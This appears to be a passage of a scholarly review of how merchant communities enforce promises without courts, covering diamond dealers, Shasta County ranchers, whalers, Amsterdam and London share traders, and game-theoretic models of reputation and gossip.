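Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) concludes that the merchants had come to trust one another less and had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Reports from around that time fit this account. In 2016 Israeli police arrested a broker on suspicion of a fraud that might amount to $65 million. OCCRP's *Israel* (2016) says three dealers had complained to the police and the losses could bankrupt at least a dozen firms.

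The following year the Israeli exchange put a retired judge in charge of disputes involving $400,000 or more. A spokeswoman told National Jeweler that no single case had prompted the change, and that it would increase the legal system's confidence in the exchange's arbitration. The chairman of the Israel Diamond Institute told JCK, another trade publication, that he hoped the appointment would renew dealers' confidence and reduce quarrels over the arbitrations. In the same article, a lawyer said that the New York club had done well in restoring the credibility of its tribunal.

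Even the president of the world federation, Ernie Blom, once doubted that a bourse's arbitrators were neutral. In 2019 three Indian companies brought a case against him at the Dubai exchange over who should pay the tax on a cancelled deal. JCK reports that Blom thought the arbitrators had conflicts of interest and asked for a more neutral venue.

These events suggest that the profits at stake shrank and dealers came to know one another less well before they lost confidence in the arbitrators. The decline was uneven. In 2014 the managing director of the Diamond Dealers Club said that online listings had drawn buyers away from long relationships, but that many were returning to dealers they knew. He considered membership a competitive advantage because it showed that the club had vetted a dealer and that arbitration was available.

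Recent criminal cases also raise doubts about how well dealers can vet each other. In 2018 a federal jury convicted two men from a larger ring in New York's diamond district. They had bought more than $4 million of small diamonds and paid for only a fraction of them, according to National Jeweler's *2 Convicted in Multimillion-Dollar Diamond ‘Bust Out’ Scheme* (2018). Fortune's *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers* (2024) describes a Manhattan dealer with a history of gemstone fraud, whom prosecutors accused of inviting other dealers to his shop and swapping their stones for laboratory-grown ones with forged inscriptions. He pleaded not guilty. If the charges are true, his record did not stop reputable dealers from bringing him their stones.

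Online trade makes it easier for a thief to pose as a trader with a good reputation. DCLA (2025) reported in October that two men had been arrested in India over diamonds worth $542,000. They and their accomplices had allegedly posed as genuine American buyers on RapNet, an online trading platform. A boycott of the name they used would punish the real buyers instead of the thieves.

Benham suggests in the Independent Institute review that artificial intelligence could change the trade again by identifying individual diamonds cheaply. Stolen stones would then be harder to sell, and dealers would have less need for family and religious ties to keep each other honest.

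## Ranchers who settle disputes by local norms

Unlike the diamond and cotton merchants, the cattle ranchers of Shasta County, in northern California, did not write their own rules or appoint judges to apply them. Ellickson went there in 1982 to test a famous example from the economist Ronald Coase, in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's crops.

Suppose the cattle would do $100 of damage a year and a fence would cost $60 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he builds the fence. If it doesn't, the farmer can offer him $70 to build it, and both gain. The fence goes up either way, and the law affects only who pays for it. Coase's reasoning assumes that bargaining costs nothing, and that the two men know their legal rights and bargain on that basis.

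Most of the countryside in Shasta County was open range, where a cattle owner generally did not have to pay if his animals strayed onto unfenced land, but in closed range he had to pay even if he had not been careless. The county's governing board could change an area from one to the other. In 1973 it closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain, and in 1982 it refused to close 96 square miles near Oak Run.

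Ellickson interviewed 73 people, including 28 landowners: eleven ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small lots popular with retired people and migrants from the cities. The others included judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He checked what people told him against court files. He did not choose the landowners at random. Many had suffered from stray cattle or fought over the range laws, so they had more reason than most to know the law and use it, though they may also have wanted to seem good neighbours.

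### What residents believed and what they did

Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew whether they lived in open or closed range. They thought that cattle owners "had the rights" in open range and that their victims had them in closed range. But even in open range, the law made an owner pay if his cattle broke through a proper fence or if he had deliberately driven them onto someone's land. Nobody Ellickson met knew all the rules, and one insurance adjuster thought the whole county was closed range.

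Most residents thought that an owner should control his animals wherever they were. One rancher compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that another man's wife had cooked. When Kevin O'Hara's cattle got through a broken fence and ate a neighbour's corn, he insisted on paying, and said he would have felt just as responsible in open range. (Ellickson changed the residents' names.)

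The law made little difference in Shasta County, as Coase's example predicts, but for the opposite reason. In his example, people can bargain around the law because bargaining is easy. People in the county ignored the law because learning and enforcing it took too much time and money for a few dollars' worth of grass, and they had easier ways to deal with a neighbour. Coase knew that real bargaining takes time and money, so the finding mainly contradicts scholars who took his example as a description of rural life.

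Ellickson also found that the law did not affect the quality of fences, but this is weaker evidence because most ranchers would have built fences under either rule. They fenced their land mainly to protect their own cattle from thieves, snow, poisonous plants and other people's bulls. Fenced pasture rented for about $10 a month for a cow and calf, and unfenced pasture for about $3. The law did make ranchers reluctant to let cattle roam in closed range, because they feared having to pay motorists who hit the animals.

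### From a mental account to a lawsuit

When a resident finds a stray, he phones the owner, who is supposed to fetch it quickly and apologise. The victim ignores minor damage. Ranchers sometimes feed a neighbour's animal for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and ask for nothing in return.

The ranchers keep a rough mental account of who owes whom. Neighbours also deal with each other over water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, so a man whose cattle stray too often can make up for it elsewhere. Larry Brennan lost hay worth $300 to $500 to the cattle of a large rancher named Frank Ellis. He turned down Ellis's offer of replacement hay, partly because he had left his own hay unfenced and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

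If the account stays out of balance, the victim can turn to gossip. One resident spread word that a rancher had been rude when he came to collect his strays, and the rancher apologised. Gossip works best on families who plan to stay in the county for generations.

Threats come next, and six landowners readily told Ellickson that they had threatened to kill an animal if it came back. Others drove strays to places where the owner would have trouble collecting them. Some went further and harmed the animals, though killing a trespassing animal was a crime. Ellickson learned of two who had shot cattle, and one rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's bull after a law enforcement official promised to have "deaf ears".

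Ellickson ranks a complaint to a county official as a more serious step than any of these, followed by a claim for money and then a lawsuit. Ranchers prided themselves on not calling officials, but ranchette owners sometimes called them. In most years nobody in the county sued over stray cattle. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall any rancher's claim for damage by strays in twenty years.

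Doug Heinz, who owned a twenty-acre ranchette near Ellis's ranch, went through most of these steps. In 1979 Ellis's cattle jumped or broke through his fence three or four times. Heinz telephoned, as a good neighbour would. Ellis's men chased the animals until they were tired enough to coax out. In the process they damaged the fence further, and they did not repair it. Gossip had no effect on Ellis. His neighbours also complained to the directors of the county Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would care what other large ranchers thought of him, but he didn't.

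Heinz bought a shotgun and called the sheriff. According to Ellis, he also warned that there might be "dead cattle". The next time cattle broke in, Heinz kept three of them for three months without telling Ellis. He gave them back when Ellis indicated he would pay for their feed, but Ellis then refused to pay. In January 1981 Heinz sued for $750. Ellis countersued for $11,500 over the weight the three animals had lost and two cows he accused Heinz of shooting, which Heinz denied. They settled that December. Heinz received $300 in damages and $100 for his lawyer, all from Ellis's insurer.

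Ellickson found only one other dispute over strays in the area that involved a lawyer. In both cases, other residents considered the people in the dispute "odd ducks" who did not understand local ways. Heinz moved away in February 1982, and Ellis, whose creditors had seized his cattle, left three months later.

One threat did work on Ellis, and it relied on the law. A member of the county board said he would support closing the range unless Ellis fenced three miles of road where his cattle endangered motorists. Ellis built the fence, which cost perhaps $10,000. When he left the county, he had his men tear it down.

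### What the hypothesis predicts

Ellickson turned these findings into a general hypothesis in his 1991 book, *Order without Law*. He predicts that members of a close-knit group develop and maintain norms that "maximize the aggregate welfare that members obtain in their workaday affairs with one another".

Each qualifier limits the claim. Power in a close-knit group has to be spread widely, so the hypothesis would not apply if one rancher could harm the others and they could not hit back. "Aggregate" refers to the members' total welfare, so a norm that costs one neighbour $10 and saves another $30 fits the hypothesis even if the first gets nothing in return. "Workaday" restricts it to everyday problems such as stray cattle. Ellickson assumes that the members' basic rights, including ownership of their land, are already secure. Only the members' welfare counts, so a norm can fit the hypothesis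 even if it harms outsiders.

### Whalers' norms

Ellickson (1989) gives an earlier version of the hypothesis in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, which covers whaling between about 1750 and 1870. He predicts that norms will keep down the sum of two losses: the trouble of reaching agreements and settling disputes, and the gains people miss by failing to cooperate.

Whalers needed such norms because one ship might harpoon a whale and lose it, and another might then kill it. A single whale could be worth over $2,000, several times what an American family earned in a year. Whaling ships were scattered across the oceans, but Ellickson argues that whalers were a close-knit group. They came from a few small ports and visited each other's ships at sea. By 1812, 149 men from the island of Nantucket, Massachusetts, had commanded British whaling ships.

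Off Greenland, a whale belonged to a crew for as long as a line held it to their boat. This rule left little to argue about, and it suited the slow, mild right whales that the British hunted there. Right whales often sank after death and surfaced days later, when the crew that killed them might be far away. The rule let anyone who found the carcass keep it.

Sperm whales swam faster and fought harder, so lines were more likely to break. Crews often tied the harpoon to a float instead of the boat, which would have left them with no claim to the whale under the Greenland rule. American whalers therefore tended to award the whale to the ship whose harpoon had struck first, as long as that ship was still chasing it. Crews could argue about whether the chase had ended, but this custom rewarded the crew that had done the hardest part.

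Sometimes two parties shared a whale. Near the Galápagos Islands, a crew that had attached a float to a sperm whale split it equally with the crew that finally took it. The first ship to reach a large school could therefore harpoon many whales and leave others to catch them. On Cape Cod, whalers killed finback whales with explosive lances, and the whales sank and later washed ashore. The whaler who had killed the whale kept it but paid the finder a small reward.

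British and American judges generally accepted these customs when whalers could prove them. Ellickson concludes that property rights can arise from custom without the state creating them.

### Objections and replies

The whalers may not have had such settled rules. The historian Deal (2011), in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, argues that whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, settled disputes case by case. He thinks scholars came to believe in a single standard because the court in *Swift v. Gifford* (1872) misunderstood whaling practice. Ellickson had also doubted that the rule in that case was as universal as the two parties agreed it was. Deal still thinks the whalers' close-knit community helped them settle disputes. If he is right, a close-knit group can keep the peace without developing the efficient rules that the hypothesis predicts.

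*Swift v. Gifford* was one of five reported American lawsuits over whales taken at sea, all of them in the Sea of Okhotsk. The other four concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862. The industry began to decline in the 1850s, and Ellickson suggests that some whalers had less reason to cooperate because they saw their careers ending.

A laboratory experiment also casts doubt on his explanation. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (2012) reports that introducing two types of prey was not enough to produce two rules of capture.

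The hypothesis is also hard to test. Ellickson concedes that explanations made with hindsight can be too neat, and he discusses two facts that fit his own explanation poorly. First, whalers used one rule for each fishing ground, although his account suggests the rules should have varied by species. He replies that a single rule was simpler where there were many species, and that crews had to prepare their equipment before they knew which species they would meet. Second, the norms helped whalers kill so many whales that they exhausted one ground after another. He replies that informal groups could not provide the scientific knowledge and worldwide monitoring needed to limit the catch. The New Englanders may even have gained by taking the whales before competitors arrived.

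These replies are plausible, but nobody has measured the costs, and almost any rule could look efficient if we assume the right costs. Ellickson's better defence is that the hypothesis rules out some norms. For example, it predicts that whalers would never let a ship keep a whale just because it had pulled the carcass away from another crew, since ships would then wait for others to do the work. Whalers never used that rule, but Ellickson already knew this when he made the argument.

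Posner (1996) argues in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms* that close-knit groups often have inefficient norms. Their members may lack information, bargain for private advantage or hold on to a moral tradition. Norms can also change slowly, because many people have to change how they react to a kind of behaviour, while a few legislators can pass a statute. Ellickson had already accepted part of this when he wrote, in discussing whaling, that a trade association or a legal system would probably handle a technically difficult task better.

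Ellickson also accepts that a group's norms can harm outsiders more than they benefit its members. The depletion of the world's whales may be one example. Another may be professors photocopying each other's articles in breach of copyright, a practice that Reason mentions from his book. Closed trading groups can also harm outsiders.

In *Beastly Neighbors*, the anthropologist Yngvesson asks who belonged to the close-knit group in Shasta County. The ranchers had old ties to county officials, while many ranchette owners were newcomers with little influence. Heinz collected 42 signatures on his petition to close the range near Oak Run, while one of his opponents' petitions collected 146. If the ranchette owners belonged to the group, its members had unequal power. If they didn't, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the ranchers' norms to take account of the ranchette owners' losses.

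Yngvesson also argues that law and neighbourliness were not separate, because residents used petitions, lawsuits and officials to put pressure on each other. The fence Ellis built along the road supports her argument, but it does not undermine Ellickson's account of ordinary disputes, in which people rarely turned to officials or courts. In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, Karsten objects more broadly that both Coase and Ellickson rely on a flawed model of people as rational calculators.

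### Neighbours and traders

A rancher cannot change neighbours unless one of them moves, whereas a merchant in Fustat who distrusted an overseas agent could hire another. The rancher has to keep living beside the neighbour he punishes, which makes small, gradual sanctions more useful than a permanent boycott.

The victim's own sanctions can also be more effective between neighbours. Suppose a rancher gets help worth $500 a year from a neighbour. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing that help for good would cost him $4,500. A merchant who loses a partner worth $500 a year but can find another worth $400 loses only $900. The neighbour may therefore be able to deter the rancher alone, while other merchants may have to join a boycott to deter the merchant.

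On the other hand, neighbours have little control over who joins them. The New York diamond club checked applicants and could expel members, but Ellis only had to buy a ranch to become a neighbour. Ranchers who let their cattle roam the mountains in summer also followed the norms less carefully than those who kept them behind fences. Ellickson suggests this was because they had fewer and shorter-lived dealings with the people whose land their cattle crossed.

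## Stock trading under unenforceable contracts in Amsterdam and London

Share traders in seventeenth-century Amsterdam had much more at stake than the ranchers of Shasta County, who usually gave up a few dollars' worth of grass when they ignored their legal rights. A trader could lose several thousand guilders on one contract, at a time when the average day's wage was about 0.9 guilders. The courts refused to enforce many of these contracts, but traders kept making them. Stringham (2003), in *The extralegal development of securities trading in seventeenth-century Amsterdam*, argues that traders kept their promises because they wanted to protect their reputations, with little help from the state. Petram (2011), in *The world's first stock exchange*, uses court records and merchants' papers to argue that the law came first, and that traders relied on reputation for contracts the courts would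 not enforce.

### Forward sales, short sales and options

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, raised about 3.7 million guilders from 1,143 investors in Amsterdam. It never returned their capital, so an investor who wanted his money back had to sell his shares. He and the buyer went to the company's office, where a bookkeeper moved the shares from one account to the other. By the 1630s traders usually dealt in shares with a face value of 3,000 guilders and quoted the price as a percentage of that. At a price of 500, a share cost 15,000 guilders, and a one-point change in the price changed that cost by 30 guilders.

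In a forward sale, two traders agree today on the price of a share that the seller will deliver later. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay 15,000 guilders in three months, and neither trader pays anything until then. If the share has fallen to 12,000 guilders by that time, the buyer must still pay 15,000 for it. The two can instead skip the delivery, and the buyer pays the seller the difference of 3,000. If the share has risen to 18,000, the seller loses 3,000 instead.

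In a short sale, a trader sells a share he does not own. He hopes the price will fall before he has to deliver it, so that he can buy one for less or collect the difference. The buyer of an option pays a fee, called a premium, for the right either to buy or to sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. If the price moves against him, he loses only the premium.

Whoever was losing on one of these contracts was tempted to walk away. But cheating was easy to recognise because a share trader, unlike a merchant with goods in a distant port, knew exactly how much the other man owed.

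### The ban on selling shares one did not own

In 1609 a group of traders sold many more Dutch East India Company shares forward than they owned. Their leader, Isaac le Maire, was a founding director of the company who had left its board in 1605 after a quarrel over his expenses. The directors accused the group of spreading bad rumours to push the price down before delivery was due, and asked the government to act, arguing that low prices harmed widows and orphans. Other shareholders replied that the company's own management had lowered the price. They also objected that if traders had to register forward sales with the company, the directors could use the information in their own dealings.

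Le Maire's scheme failed anyway. In 1610 the company paid its first dividend, in mace, and the share price rose. Petram cites an estimate that the group lost 45,000 guilders. Le Maire left Amsterdam the next year.

In February 1610 the States General, the national assembly, banned the sale of shares that the seller did not own. Traders had to register each forward sale with the company within a month, or the buyer could have the contract annulled. The authorities repeated the ban in 1621, 1623, 1624, 1630, 1636 and 1677, which suggests that traders were ignoring it. Their printed contracts included a clause in which both sides waived the right to rely on the ban. From 1621 the ban voided any contract with such a clause, but traders kept using the forms. One of these traders was a judge of the High Council, which heard appeals from the province's main court.

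Forward sales remained legal if the seller owned the share, and the courts enforced them. A short seller had no such protection. He lost money if the price rose, and if it fell, the buyer could go to court and escape the contract, leaving the seller with no gain. It therefore made sense to sell short only to someone who would pay without being forced to.

### De la Vega's account

Stringham relies mainly on Joseph Penso de la Vega, whose *Confusión de confusiones* (1688) explains the Amsterdam market through conversations between a merchant, a philosopher and a shareholder. De la Vega wrote that a trader who used the ban to escape a debt would "appeal to Frederick", meaning Frederick Henry, the country's chief executive when some of the bans were issued. Some losing traders did this, but others sold their last valuables to pay. In the rush after unexpected news, merchants made large deals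 without a broker as a witness, yet a man's words were "held sacred even in the case of a price difference of 50%".

Traders had to earn this kind of trust. In one of the conversations, a newcomer worries that nobody will give him credit, and the shareholder advises him to begin with options until he has built a reputation. Men with poor reputations did not dare to attempt substantial business. Stringham concludes that the threat of collective punishment kept traders honest.

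The trade in "ducaton shares" seems to support him. Few people could afford a whole share, so from 1683 speculators bet on imaginary shares a tenth of the size, with each point worth 3 guilders. A private cashier recorded the deals for a small fee. On the first day of each month, two impartial men from the exchange told him the price of a real share, and the losers paid the winners. De la Vega says they paid more punctually than people who traded whole shares. But he also says that a court had classed these deals as bets, so a loser could refuse to pay without appealing to Frederick.

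Stringham doubts that religious ties explain the traders' honesty, because at the end of the 17th century Amsterdam had up to 500 licensed brokers, and only about 50 of them were Jewish. But those brokers dealt in all kinds of goods, and according to Petram, Portuguese Jews dominated the trade in company shares from the 1660s.

Petram also questions de la Vega's reliability. He thinks the book was meant to entertain, and he has not found de la Vega's name in the traders' records. De la Vega put the share price at 365 in late August 1688, but the letters of Jeronimus Velters, a trader at the time, give a low of 463 for that month. Petram still considers the book a very good guide to the types of contract in use, though it is weaker evidence of how often people kept them.

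### What the courts settled

Petram found thirty lawsuits about shares at the Court of Holland, the provincial court of appeal, from 1610 to 1630, or about 1 per cent of its cases. After 1640 the proportion fell to about 0.2 per cent, even though trade was growing. The company's Amsterdam office registered 368 share transfers in 1609 and 1,604 in 1672.

Petram attributes this to the early judgments, which had made the law predictable. In one case, Allert van Balck had sold a share to Hans Bouwer, who had sold one to Jan Rotgans. Van Balck agreed to transfer his share directly to Rotgans, and Bouwer then fled the city without paying what he owed. Van Balck asked for the share back, but three courts turned him down, the last in 1622. If he had won, buyers would have had to worry about whether a share's previous owners had paid for it.

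In a case from 1614, a trader had bought a forward contract for a share and then signed it over to a third man. The court held that the third man could demand the share from either the trader or the original seller. This made it safer to take over a contract when the original seller was a stranger.

The fall in the number of lawsuits may not mean that fewer people sued, because most disputes would have started in Amsterdam's local court, whose archive is lost. If the law had become predictable, fewer people would have appealed, but just as many may have sued. The courts also remained important for deciding who owned a share. *Courting conflict* (Ekama, 2018) describes shareholders who took the company's regional branches to the High Council over ownership.

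Traders made their own rules where the courts were unhelpful. Judges let a forward buyer claim his share months after the agreed date, so he could wait until the price suited him. From the 1630s traders expected each other to settle within about three weeks. The courts did not treat this custom as law, but by the end of the 1680s printed contracts included it, along with a fine of 7.50 guilders a day for settling late on a standard share.

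The courts enforced the ban on short sales. In 1633 Severijn Haeck persuaded the Court of Holland to annul a purchase because the seller had not owned the share, even though the seller had offered him one as soon as Haeck threatened to sue. Sebastiaen da Cunha did the same on a larger scale. In 1665 he bought forward contracts from nine traders, and war with England then drove the price down from about 490 to 315. If he had bought one share from each trader at the peak, he stood to lose about 47,000 guilders. The sellers did not come to court, and the judges annulled the contracts in 1667.

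Any buyer losing money on a short sale could have tried this, but Petram found only two who did so at the Court of Holland, Haeck and Da Cunha. Others may have won in the local court and left no trace. But a buyer would normally have begun by sending a notary to demand proof that the seller owned the share. The notaries' records survive, and they contain hardly any such demands after the first years of the market.

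### The trading clubs

Petram thinks buyers paid because they made their riskiest deals among people whose good opinion they needed. From about the 1660s, regular traders met in private clubs. He can name one, the Collegie vande Actionisten (society of share traders), which existed from at least 1672 to 1678. Its members met in the evenings at an inn between the exchange and Dam Square.

The ledgers of two Portuguese Jewish merchants, Jacob Athias and Manuel Levy Duarte, show how much business the clubs could support. In 1683 and 1684 their forward trades totalled between 200,000 and 2,000,000 guilders a month. Their registered holding in the company never exceeded 3,000 guilders at face value, or about 13,000 at market prices, so most of their sales must have been short sales, which no court would enforce. Their purchases and sales roughly cancelled out, so they were not betting millions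 on a fall in the price.

Athias and Levy Duarte regularly traded forward with Christians at the clubs. Petram found few forward sales between Jews and Christians outside the clubs, though the two groups often made safer deals with each other. In one type, now called a repo, a borrower handed over a share as security for a loan, and the lender could sell it if the borrower did not repay. The clubs therefore seem to have helped Jews and Christians trust each other. This fits Stringham's view that reputation did not depend on a shared religion, although most of the people in the ledgers were Portuguese Jews.

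Little is known for certain about how the clubs admitted and disciplined members. Petram suggests that a newcomer needed a member to speak for him, and that the others shut out anyone who broke his promises. He also thinks a committee settled disputes. He has no direct evidence of one, but infers it from the word *collegie*, which implies a governing body, and from similar groups. Tulip traders' clubs in the 1630s had committees that judged quarrels, and eighteenth-century rules for the share traders' settlement meetings provided for fines and a board to decide disputes. In 1704 four regular participants told a notary that traders in the clubs rarely put their deals in writing.

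If Petram is right, the clubs were more like the New York diamond club than the loose network Stringham describes. In Stringham's account, brokers had no formal rules and could not exclude a cheat, only refuse to deal with him. The difference mattered most to outsiders. In the early 1720s George Morton Pitt wrote to his cousin, Lord Londonderry, about disreputable men on the Amsterdam exchange who bought forwards and sold options, then refused to pay if they lost. Amsterdam merchants knew who these men were and avoided them, but foreigners did not know, and some traded with them.

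### The crashes of 1672 and 1688

The share price fell from 566 in July 1671 to 290 a year later, after England and France had declared war on the Dutch. In January 1672, Jacob Lopes de Castro Gago had agreed to buy two shares at about 486 and 487. When payment fell due in May, the price was 325, and he stood to lose almost 10,000 guilders. He answered that the sellers had sold him only "air" and that he would obey the ban. With a discount factor of 0.9, honouring the contracts would have been worthwhile only if his reputation was worth at least about 1,080 guilders a year to him.

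One refusal to pay could lead to others. Suppose a trader has bought a share forward at 480 and sold another at 500 for the same date. He expects to make 20 points, or 600 guilders, whatever happens to the price. If it falls to 300, he owes his seller 5,400 guilders and his buyer owes him 6,000. If the buyer cites the ban and refuses to pay, the trader has to find the 5,400 himself and may cite the ban too. Even a cautious trader therefore depended on the honesty of people further along the chain.

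The notarial records in which Petram found traders openly relying on the ban to avoid payment all date from 1672. Balthasar da Cunha, one of the largest traders, was also in trouble that year, but he did not go back on his forward deals. He signed over two houses and some shares in June.

In 1688 the share price fell from about 547 in July to 416 in October, around the time the Dutch were preparing to invade England. Petram found no similar wave of refusals. Frans Pardicque became insolvent that October because another trader had not paid him, but he let his creditors claim on his estate and did not try to have his purchases annulled. Petram suggests that the fall, about half as large as in 1672, was too small to make refusing to honor a contract worth the loss of a good name, and that nobody started a chain of refusals. Traders may also have chosen their partners more carefully after 1672,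 since he says that year taught them how risky forward trading was.

The Amsterdam market therefore supports Stringham's claim that people can keep large financial promises without a court to enforce them, as long as no single loss is too great. But it does not show that the market could have developed without courts. The clubs' members were betting on the price of a share whose ownership the law protected, and Petram doubts that the clubs could have developed without that protection.

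He contrasts them with the tulip traders of 1636–7, who also traded in clubs. After tulip prices collapsed, many of them sued for payment, and they lost confidence in the market when the judges refused to rule. The share traders knew beforehand which contracts the courts would not enforce, so they could choose carefully whom to make them with.

### London's coffee houses

*The Emergence of the London Stock Exchange as a Self-Policing Club* (Stringham, 2002) describes how London's stockbrokers moved from the Royal Exchange to the coffee houses. At the Exchange they had worked among grocers, druggists and clothiers. In 1696 Parliament passed an act to license brokers and limit their number. By 1698 most of those who dealt in shares had left for the coffee houses of Exchange Alley, where the act did not apply to them. The best known of these coffee houses was Jonathan's.

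In 1734, fourteen years after the boom and crash in shares known as the South Sea Bubble, Parliament went further with Barnard's Act. The act banned options and short sales, and forbade traders to settle a contract by paying the difference in price.

Traders continued to make these bargains. In his lectures of 1766, the economist Adam Smith said that the law gave no redress to someone who bought stock for future delivery and did not receive it. He compared such bargains to large gambling debts, which people paid on time although no court would make them. He said that stockjobbers, as share traders were called, would be "turned out" if they did not keep their credit. A dealer who made twenty contracts a day, he argued, would lose more by looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating his neighbours.

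Smith explained why a dealer would want to pay, but he did not say how many failed to. Thomas Mortimer, writing in 1761, reported some defaulters at almost every settlement day. Other traders called such a man a "lame duck" and banned him from Jonathan's, though he could still work as a broker elsewhere. Some lame ducks later came back and dealt with people who had not heard about their defaults. The brokers then began to write defaulters' names on a blackboard, so traders no longer had to rely on gossip.

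The blackboard could warn people about a man only after he had defaulted. Mortimer also noted that often neither the broker nor his customer had any money to settle with. Fear for their reputations could not make such men pay, so the brokers had good reason to check people before letting them trade.

### From coffee house to closed exchange

In 1762, a group of 150 brokers agreed to rent Jonathan's coffee house for their own use, at £8 a year each. A broker they had thrown out sued and won a ruling that the coffee house had no right to exclude him. In 1773, a group of brokers acquired their own building, which they soon named the Stock Exchange. But anyone could enter for a daily fee, which was too low to keep out people the others distrusted.

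The owners replaced it in 1801 with a subscription of ten guineas a year, and a committee voted on each applicant. Members who broke the rules had to pay fines, which went to charity. One man refused to pay because he did not accept that the new rules applied to him, and within months the arrangement failed. The brokers who wanted a stricter club raised money for a members-only building at Capel Court by issuing 400 shares, with a limit of four per person. In 1810 some of the excluded brokers backed a bill in Parliament to create an open public market, but the exchange stayed closed to non-members.

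Stringham uses this history to argue that traders can make and enforce rules without direction from the state. The brokers did design their own system, in spite of Parliament and at least one court. But they did not think shunning lame ducks was enough while the market was open to everyone, and they spent about forty years trying to control who came in. They also needed a legal right to exclude people, which they did not have at Jonathan's.

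London's brokers could also take some disputes to court. The legal historian Stuart Banner studied how England and the United States regulated share trading from the late seventeenth century to 1860. According to Petram's summary, Banner found that the authorities often disliked the trade and banned particular kinds of contract, but courts kept enforcing share contracts because judges applied general legal principles and paid little attention to public opinion. A broker at Jonathan's might therefore have been able to enforce some deals in court, while relying only on his customers' reputations for others. Stringham has no London ledgers like those of Athias and Levy Duarte to show how much of the trade was of each kind, so London is weaker evidence than Amsterdam that reputation can replace a court.

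## How large the group can be before the threat fails

London's brokers needed their blackboard because Exchange Alley had grown too large for them to rely on gossip. Scholars disagree about whether community enforcement works only in small groups, where word soon reaches everyone, or in groups of any size that keep good records.

### How long the news can take

The overseas agent in Palermo could gain 10 by cheating, and a general boycott from the next period on would cost him 18. If the news takes six periods to spread and the boycott starts only then, it costs him 10.6 and still deters him. At seven periods it costs 9.6, and he cheats. (If the victim stops hiring him at once, the others have two more periods to find out.)

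If everyone who knows about the theft tells one new person each period, the number who know doubles each time and reaches 64 after six periods. If the agent's discount factor were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the boycott could start as late as the 27th period, when about 134 million people would know. Real gossip is slower, because people repeat it to those who have already heard it and some don't pass it on. Still, if each person who hears the news spreads it, a small increase in patience can let the threat work in a much larger group.

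Fast news is no help if a trader can cheat several partners before any of them finds out. If the agent is holding goods for two merchants and keeps both lots, he gains 20 and can lose at most 18, so he cheats however quickly they warn the others. (An AI agent may be able to deal with far more than two parties at once.)

Wolitzky describes a result by the economists Bernheim and Whinston that the number of partners a trader has makes no difference to his honesty if his dealings with them are identical, happen at the same time and are visible to everybody. He gains more by cheating all of them, but he also has proportionally more to lose. An agent with twice as much regular trade would lose 36 by stealing 20, so it would not steal. The danger comes from someone who can take on more goods or credit without having more lasting business, like the buyers convicted in New York's diamond district.

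### Honesty between neighbours

News also tends to stay near where it started. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, models traders spread around a circle, where distance may be geographic, economic or social. Distant partners offer larger gains from trade, but traders meet their neighbours more often, and news of cheating mostly reaches the victim's neighbours. Each trader deals with one partner in the first period and another in the second. The second partner may not have heard how the trader treated the first.

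The agent in Palermo stays honest if a boycott would cover at least 56 per cent of his future trade. If he cheats a nearby merchant, the people who hear about it may account for 80 per cent of that trade, and he loses 14.4. If he cheats a distant merchant, they may account for only 20 per cent, and he loses 3.6. He is therefore honest with the nearby merchant but not the distant one, even though trade with the distant merchant could have produced more.

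In a small enough world, everyone is close enough to everyone else for all trade to be honest. Dixit finds that when the world grows beyond that size, the distance over which traders stay honest is likely to shrink. A trader in a larger world will do more of his future business far away, so he cares less about what any one neighbourhood thinks of him. If the share of his trade with people who hear the gossip falls from 60 to 50 per cent, a boycott costs him 9 instead of 10.8, and he starts to cheat people he used to treat honestly.

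Outside enforcement, such as a court, could restore honesty, but it is worth paying for only in a large community. A medium-sized community can therefore do worst. Suppose courts cost 1,000 a year to run and mistrust costs each trader 2 a year. A community of 100 that is small enough to be honest without courts loses nothing. A community of 300 that is too large for gossip to keep traders honest loses 600 a year, which is less than the courts would cost. With 5,000 traders, the courts cost each of them only 0.20 a year. Even then, a large community that pays for enforcement may do no better than a small one that governs itself.

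*Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* similarly argues that once a network is large enough, formal law is cheaper than monitoring and gossip, even with the fixed cost of setting it up.

Small groups can also link up without merging. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* models a market divided into sub-markets, each with a monitor who can detect cheating there. The monitors tell one another about cheating, so traders can deal safely across sub-markets. The diamond bourses similarly tell each other about members who have not paid. If Bernstein is right about the Maghribis, the merchants who bridged their clusters passed on such news informally.

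### Punishment by contagion

In all these cases, traders know who cheated. Kandori showed that people can sometimes cooperate even when they don't know this. In his model, they meet in random pairs, cannot recognise one another, and know only what has happened to them personally.

Suppose an honest deal brings each partner 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 1 + g, and the partner loses L. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone is honest until somebody cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. After a single act of cheating, the victim cheats his next partner, who cheats another, and before long the first cheater meets only people who cheat him. Because the number of cheaters grows exponentially at first, cheating spreads through even a large group fairly soon, so patient traders do not want to start it.

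But a victim must also be willing to spread the cheating, and a patient victim might prefer to stay honest and slow the collapse of cooperation. Ellison (1994) solved this in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* by making the punishment milder. In one version, all the traders start cooperating again when they see a public random signal, which appears occasionally. The signals come just often enough that an honest trader gains nothing by cheating first. Once cheating has begun to spread, there is less cooperation left to protect, so a victim does best to cheat too.

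Contagion works poorly in some kinds of trade. Wolitzky gives the example of a market where sellers choose the quality of their goods and buyers decide whether to buy. A buyer who has just received bad goods has no reason to turn down the next seller, who is very probably still honest. Theorists have found a solution, but it requires a long opening phase during which cheating has no immediate consequences.

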